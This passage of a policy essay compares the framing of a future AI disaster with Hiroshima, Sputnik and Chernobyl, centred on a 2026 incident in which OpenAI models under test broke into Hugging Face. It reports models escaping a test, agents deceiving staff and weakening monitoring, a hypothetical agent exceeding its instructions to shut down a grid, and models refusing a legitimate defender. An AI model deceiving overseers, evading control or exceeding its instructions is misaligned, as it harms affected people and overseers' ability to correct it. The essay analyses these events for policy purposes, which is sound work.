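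The point about Germany is historically sound, but it does not transfer easily to AI, because American and Chinese companies really are competing and each side can see the models the other releases. The bomb project also continued after the original reason for it was gone, and that part of the history does apply to AI. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the work went on for the motives Goldberg described, momentum and reputation, until the army used the bomb on Japan, which nobody had been racing. One could therefore ask someone who supports an AI race because of China what would make them stop.

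*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects on different grounds. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They accept that AI is as important to national security as nuclear weapons, and want the United States to stay competitive. But they think a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would endanger the country that began it. The project would need a huge site that satellites could easily see, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have to expect either permanent American dominance or an American AI that had escaped control, so it would have good reason to attack the site before the work was finished.

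Their evidence from the nuclear age is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Fear of a rival's breakthrough can push people towards a first strike, but neither attack took place. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", which ought to alarm China for the same reasons as a government one.

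Their solution, taken from the Cold War, is for each country to deter the others from seizing a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any attempt, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They want the centres built far from cities so that an attack would spare civilians.

The mayors of the two bombed cities reject nuclear deterrence, the model for this scheme. *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reported that Nagasaki's Shiro Suzuki called deterrence "extremely dangerous and fragile" in August 2026, because 1945 had shown that people are capable of using nuclear weapons. Hiroshima's Kazumi Matsui had also criticised deterrence three days earlier, according to the Associated Press. Both were speaking about nuclear weapons, and destroying a data centre would do less harm than destroying a city. But Suzuki's objection that a threat works only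 until somebody carries it out also applies to threats of sabotage.

Ferguson prefers negotiated arms control for AI. He compares the present with the years around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict nuclear tests and later their arsenals. Because he draws his lesson from a war that the two powers narrowly avoided, he can recommend restraint without judging Truman's decision to bomb Japan.

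### Hiroshima as a place to discuss AI

In Japan, people have used Hiroshima more as a place to discuss AI than as an argument about it. On 9 and 10 July 2024, more than 150 people from thirteen countries met there to discuss AI. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports that leaders of eleven religions signed the Rome Call, a statement of principles for AI, in the Peace Memorial Park. Representatives of the Japanese government, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco attended. A survivor of the bombing gave testimony before the signing, according to Worldwide Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence*.

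The organisers explained their choice of Hiroshima in the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), calling the city a testament to "the consequences of destructive technology". That phrase presents technology as the cause and leaves out the race against Germany that produced the bomb and the government that dropped it, much as the cenotaph's inscription leaves out its grammatical subject. Rome Call's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) quotes Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who headed the Vatican academy behind the meeting, asking that technology become "a driver of peace and reconciliation". In *Message of the Holy Father Francis* (2024), Pope Francis reminded the participants that a machine makes technical choices, while human beings can decide in their hearts.

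Religion News Service noted that the participants talked more about how AI might contribute to peace than about its apocalyptic dangers. The Rome Call asks for transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. None of these principles would forbid a weapon or slow a race, which may be why technology companies could support them. The signatories want AI used well, which is closer to the support survivors' organisations once gave to nuclear power than to their demand that nuclear weapons be abolished. The organisers also issued a separate appeal in Hiroshima, which went further and called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts.

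Japan's government has also attached Hiroshima's name to AI policy. In 2023, Japan chaired the G7 and hosted its leaders in Hiroshima. There the G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary guidelines for developers. The process is named after the meeting place, but the name also carries the city's association with peace.

Survivors have a more direct concern, which doesn't rely on an analogy between AI and the bomb. They worry about AI controlling nuclear weapons. In January 2025 Terumi Tanaka of Nihon Hidankyo discussed this online with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who now warns of its dangers. The physicians' organisation IPPNW, which publicised the event, argues that several times a false alarm or standing orders would have led to a launch if a person had not decided to disregard them. Replacing that person with a machine would remove the safeguard.

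Hiroshima is meanwhile using AI to preserve memories of the bombing. *Hiroshima City films A-bomb testimony to develop AI system for simulated dialogue* (Shimotaka, 2024) describes officials filming Sadao Yamamoto, a 93-year-old survivor, so that people can one day ask him questions on a screen. Schoolchildren talked with him during the filming so that the developers could use the conversations.

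### One wartime fear, several lessons

Some of the bomb's makers worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Torenberg gives this worry to McBombalds, whose staff write a memo about it before going ahead with the test. The Common Dreams article uses it as evidence that even wartime scientists recognised a limit. It quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking in 1942 that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the highest risk Compton would accept, which was three in a million. The calculated risk was lower, so the test went ahead. They fear that governments racing to build AI would accept a chance of disaster above ten percent.

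Compton's limit may be the most useful part of this history for people who build AI, whether or not the United States was right to bomb Japan. But it is hard to apply to AI. Physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, but nobody has a comparable calculation for losing control of an AI system, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that repeated large-scale tests could themselves cause the disaster.

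An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, identifies a related weakness in the comparison. Keeping nuclear weapons safe mainly means controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, because a bomb has no aims of its own, whereas an advanced AI system might. Torenberg's choice between a government and a company assumes that the weapon will obey whoever holds it.

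The essay also questions whether AI will have a moment like August 1945. The explosions over Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone at once what the bomb could do, whereas electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. Aircraft carrying paper filters detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust, but rival governments may have no similar way to tell when one of them has built a superintelligence.

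## Could an AI disaster be framed as a reason to race?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some experts had long expected governments to ignore the dangers of AI until something like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident happened. A warning shot is an event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to the public and governments without being the final catastrophe. People who want more caution have often hoped that such an event would settle the argument in their favour. After the Hugging Face break-in, some called for a slowdown, while others wanted the United States to compete harder with China.

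### Readings of the Hugging Face incident

The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sorted the first reactions into three narratives. The first was that the incident proved how good the models were. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done everything on their own. The second was that the models were dangerous because they were so good. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, renewed calls for an international ban on developing it. The third was that OpenAI had been careless. The company admitted that it had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and the security specialist Dan Guido called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

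Klonick prefers the third narrative. She argues that the other two accept OpenAI's flattering description of its models, and that this description leads lawmakers to the wrong remedy. A kill switch is meant for a machine that is too powerful, and it does nothing about a company that disabled its own safeguards, had no duty to report what it was doing, and faced no clear liability for the harm. Klonick would require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors examine how they run tests, and make them liable to third parties. J. B. Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, takes much the same view in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026). He calls the incident a foreseeable failure of governance and wants binding rules.

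Klonick's point about remedies is persuasive, but the narratives are less separate than she suggests. A careless laboratory could not have caused the break-in with a weak model. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed in October that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring while doing ordinary coding work, which carelessness alone does not explain.

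The first new bill in Congress came from the second narrative. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, explains that the power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

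The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), it excludes anything that happens during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. This supports Klonick's complaint that lawmakers were responding to the story told about the incident rather than to what happened.

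The argument for competing harder came mainly from one detail of Hugging Face's defence. When the company investigated the break-in, the American models it tried refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. People drew very different conclusions from this:

- Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Kahn and Forlini that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones, so that companies and government agencies need not rely on China.
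- Junade Ali, a security expert, blamed "overzealous security guardrails" in Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). On this view American companies had been too cautious about what their models would do for customers.
- Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models, and thought they would then have to defend the organisations they had disarmed.
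- Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, drew the lesson that treating every Chinese model as a threat can hurt American security. A ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help.

Delangue went further than Lohn and said that China was winning the AI race. As evidence, he cited Chinese models' 41 percent share of downloads from his site over the past year, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. The article also notes that his whole business is hosting open models and that American companies still lead on many of the hardest tests. Delangue does not clearly belong to either camp, because he also wants companies to be required to disclose any cyberattack by an AI agent.

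CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* describes an August letter in which five Democratic senators cited competition with China as they criticized the administration. They thought it had been too passive about Hugging Face but had overstepped in June, when it used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. The senators warned that such unpredictability would drive customers to Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price had nearly doubled while the controls lasted.

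The senators wanted a clear account of the government's standards and legal powers. They used the rivalry with China to argue for better rules rather than to call for a race. The rivalry can therefore justify more kinds of policy than critics of the race argument often assume, but by the senators' own reasoning it can't justify rules that would slow American companies down.

### What governments did

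At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to slow down. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The companies promised more than the law required. After further incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. Four customers sued, alleging that the companies' coordinated slowdown broke competition law. President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" that month, promised not to hinder the industry's growth. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on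 internal controls and outside auditors. In October federal agencies added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during tests.

California did pass binding laws. In September its governor signed one that sets up a system for certifying independent evaluators of AI and another that requires AI auditors to register. Both bills had been before the legislature since 2025, so the incident may have helped them pass but was not why they were introduced.

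Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill. It would let the government ask a court to block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody, would almost certainly not have met that standard. Safety campaigners called the draft too weak, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

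A different scandal produced a binding federal rule within three weeks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspected Chinese intelligence operation aimed at the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reports of which became public on 29 October. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Members of both parties wanted to go further. The Hugging Face break-in had happened four months earlier, and there was still no binding federal rule on how laboratories test their models.

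This comparison is a little unfair, because the Commerce Department already had power over exports, while rules for laboratories would probably need a new law. But a government that wants to act quickly uses the powers it has, and many of Washington's existing powers over AI are meant to keep technology from China. After any shock, it would therefore be easier to respond quickly by racing China than by regulating laboratories. This may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

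A much deadlier event has led to less agreement about its cause. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military choose targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

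While the cause remains in dispute, each side can keep the remedy it already preferred. If old intelligence was to blame, the remedy is better data, and vendors will offer AI systems to check it. If officers trusted the system too readily, the remedy is slower decisions and more human review.

### Why a shock can speed up or slow down

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a problem nobody can ignore coincides with a workable proposal and favourable politics. A disaster supplies the problem, but which proposal benefits depends largely on what people had prepared beforehand.

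The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 harmed nobody, but it is the best-known shock that led to a race. Most Americans already knew vaguely about Soviet rockets and hydrogen bombs, but now they could hear the satellite's signal on the radio and imagine a larger satellite carrying a warhead. An American admiral dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but few people shared his calm. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for scientific education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was three times its level before Sputnik.

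Advocates of more spending on science had been asking for money since the 1940s, so their proposal was ready. Sputnik also belonged to a rival, so the danger seemed to be falling behind, and hardly anyone concluded that rockets themselves were the problem. Politicians then exaggerated how far behind the United States was. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap", though the United States turned out to be ahead.

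If an AI disaster happened, a similar story would already be in circulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing published a national plan for AI. It acknowledges that some people who spread the story believe it, while others want government contracts or looser rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of an AI arms race has become a central argument against domestic regulation and has reduced international initiatives to statements of principle.

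*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, but might feel forced to try if Americans insist on a race. Chinese companies do compete with American ones, as the popularity of Chinese models on Hugging Face shows, and a frightened public may mistake this for proof that the Chinese government is racing for superintelligence.

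Even when a disaster clearly comes from the technology itself, people can find reasons to carry on. One is that their own version would have been safer. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, Western reactor builders pointed out that the Soviet design lacked the heavy containment building usual in the West. Fallout from Chernobyl reached both France and Italy, but France went on building reactors, while Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and Italy closed its plants.

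Another reason to race is defence. In November 2025, after a hacking group used its Claude models to attack other organisations, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made the models useful to attackers also made them crucial for defenders. This may well be true, but by that reasoning every successful attack is a reason to build a stronger model.

Chernobyl is also the best example of a disaster leading to international agreement. Swedish workers detected the radiation two days after the explosion, and its source was soon beyond doubt. Fallout crossed many borders, so other governments had their own people to protect. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and counted the Soviet Union as a member. Within five months it had produced two modest treaties, which obliged governments to warn one another about accidents and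 to help, but did not restrict how anyone built or ran a reactor.

Other disasters fit this pattern fairly well. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 harmed no other country and led to reforms in the United States but no treaty. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a ban on the chemicals responsible, partly because a United Nations agency had spent years preparing one and the largest manufacturer was developing substitutes. COVID-19 spread to almost every country and killed millions of people, yet governments took more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, and the United States stayed out. By then, China and the United States were blaming each other for the virus, and nobody had settled where it came from.

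It is easy to find a pattern in a handful of famous cases, and these conditions overlap. Still, the Hugging Face incident met few of them. Its cause was clear once OpenAI admitted responsibility, but both the company responsible and the victim were American, and no international body had the authority or expertise to respond. On this evidence, voluntary promises were about what one should have expected.

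### One power failure, told three ways

Suppose a power failure leaves forty million people in the eastern United States without electricity for a week in winter, and several hundred of them die. Investigators eventually establish that a criminal gang wanted to lock an electricity company's billing records and demand a ransom. The gang used an AI agent it had built on a Chinese model that anyone can download. The agent learned about the grid's weaknesses from an American laboratory's model, whose safeguards failed. It then went beyond the gang's instructions and shut down the grid.

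Three speakers could each tell this story without misstating how it happened. The table divides each account into the parts of a frame that Entman describes.

| | A rival's model | A domestic laboratory's model | A criminal's misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The country is exposed to Chinese technology | Companies release systems they cannot control | Dangerous people can get powerful tools |
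| Cause | China's lead in freely available models | Weak safeguards and a hurried release | A gang that wanted money |
| Moral judgement | Beijing is reckless or hostile | The company put sales before safety | The gang is guilty and its tools are neutral |
| Remedy | Ban Chinese models, tighten chip controls and build better American ones | Audits, liability, shutdown powers and slower releases | Arrests, identity checks, limits on downloads and AI for defence |
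| Likely effect on racing | Faster | Slower | Little change, with more spending on defensive AI |

The first account would probably spread fastest, because it gives the public an enemy and requires nothing of American companies. Opponents of the second could readily object that rules for American laboratories would give China the lead. Companies could accept the third most easily, because they would lose some customers but would not face questions about how quickly they develop new models.

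None of the three speakers has much reason to emphasize that the agent exceeded its instructions. For people who fear losing control of AI, that is the most important fact, but it could disappear from the story unless someone was already prepared to explain why it mattered.

Blaming a disaster on a rival's technology or a careless laboratory would not determine the remedy. After an accident caused by a rival's model, the Chinese government might discover that its electricity companies use the same model, and the accident could then lead to cooperation, as Chernobyl did. A story about a careless American laboratory could lead the US government to take over the laboratory and speed up its work, as part of a new Manhattan Project.

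The timing of the evidence would matter too. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. During those five days, the public did not know whose models had done it, although Hugging Face correctly suspected a leading laboratory. In a country that had lost electricity, five days would be long enough for politicians to blame China and commit themselves to a response, whatever investigators found later.

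### Surveys on the AI race

American opinion gives some support to both sides. In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans considered it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Among those who thought either China or the United States was ahead, three times as many named China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that men and older people cared more about American dominance. Both groups also think more favourably of the 1945 bombings.

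People can want their country to lead in AI without accepting any risk to get there. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment on this by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. All their respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles that made different arguments about the race, one of them nationalist. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". A person can agree that a race is dangerous and still want to win it, and may not notice any conflict until somebody points it out.

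Newer polls do mention that stricter AI rules might cause the United States to lose its lead, and most respondents still choose caution. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even with this warning. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices, pairing most options with the strongest objection to them and wording some in several ways. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that mandatory safety standards won every time they were offered.

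The threat from China still has some effect on public opinion. America's New Majority Project, a conservative pollster, found that more people feared Chinese leadership in AI than feared rapid development at home. It concluded that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", but rapid development remained a minority position. It is reassuring that neither this pollster nor the AI Policy Institute found a majority for racing, since the two want opposite policies.

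Attitudes abroad also matter, because a race involves at least two countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. In its main experiment, people compared invented policies with randomly varied features, and tended to prefer safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Respondents who thought AI was riskier wanted more regulation, while their political ideology made no difference. Public opinion in China and the United States would therefore allow an agreement, although Chinese citizens have little say in the matter.

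Campaigners have already tested the Hugging Face incident as a message. In July and August, a research firm played arguments to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the most compelling case for safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophes. On its own, the incident may mean little to people who have never heard of a sandbox or a frontier model. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would change their minds.

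These surveys mostly asked about AI policy in calm conditions. In the Iran experiments, support for killing civilians rose with the danger to American soldiers, and a preference for careful regulation might similarly weaken after an attack blamed on China. A better experiment would describe the same disaster to everyone, such as the power failure above, and vary only whose model caused it. Researchers could then ask whether people wanted to slow down, compete harder or negotiate.

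### Whether a disaster is needed, or would help

Some people who worry about AI think this discussion gives disasters too much weight. They argue that in the past, politicians could wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were seldom at risk, but an AI that escaped human control would threaten presidents and generals along with everybody else. These people think that once leaders understand this, they should treat the danger as they would the threat of war, without first seeing a catastrophe.

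There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American security officials in April 2026 because of what it could do to computer systems, and the administration had become much more willing to intervene even before OpenAI's models attacked anyone. But the officials were alarmed about hacking, which they already understood. Nuclear weapons are also a discouraging precedent. American and Soviet leaders grasped very early that these weapons could destroy them, and both governments said in 1946 that they wanted to abolish them. They could not agree on how, and each built thousands. Leaders who feel personally threatened may decide that it is safest to get the weapon first.

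A more troubling objection is that companies could use a disaster to argue for building smarter AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, reasons that a truly superhuman AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that humanity survives will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and companies could blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a biological weapon, companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, or that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

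The same page offers a grim reason for hope. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a small AI disaster in the same way, but people who want to race could use it equally well.

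I think the objection is right about technical lessons and too pessimistic about political ones.

Isolating tests better will not contain a system that can outwit its testers. But Lau and colleagues observed in September that, after the summer's incidents, public debate in the United States had moved from cyberattacks to the loss of human control. A weak system can show people that developers do not fully control what they build, which is also true of stronger systems.

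### Where the comparison with 1945 fails

The United States chose to bomb Hiroshima, the weapon worked as its designers intended, and the United States won the war. Nobody would have wanted an AI disaster of the kind discussed here, so people could tell different stories about it.

The necessity account would not fit an AI disaster, at least in its original form. Stimson could argue that the deaths in Hiroshima had prevented more deaths elsewhere, but no company could claim that a week without electricity had saved lives. It could only say that the benefits of AI were worth the risk, or that stopping would let a worse developer win. Both arguments are about the future and would be harder to believe just after a disaster.

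The victims in 1945 were enemy civilians, and the victors then occupied their country and censored what they wrote. The victims of an AI accident might well be the developer's own customers and fellow citizens, able to speak, sue and vote straight away. But everyone knew in 1945 who had dropped the bomb, whereas the culprit in an AI disaster might be unknown for weeks, and the company with the best evidence would have the most to lose by sharing it.

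Rivalry would also matter sooner after an AI disaster than it did after the atomic bombings. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until four years later, but several companies in at least two countries already build advanced AI. If one laboratory stopped after an accident, it would immediately see others carry on.

A deliberate and successful use of AI in war would be much closer to the bombings of 1945. If a government believed that an AI system had won a war quickly and spared its soldiers, it could defend the civilian deaths much as Stimson did, and the public might accept that defence for decades. The Minab strike belongs more in this category than among accidents, because it was an act of war, even if nobody meant to hit a school.

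If an AI disaster were an accident, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll would be a better guide than Hiroshima. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and the fallout reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone. The petition that followed in Japan did not end the tests. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they continued testing underground and the arms race went on.
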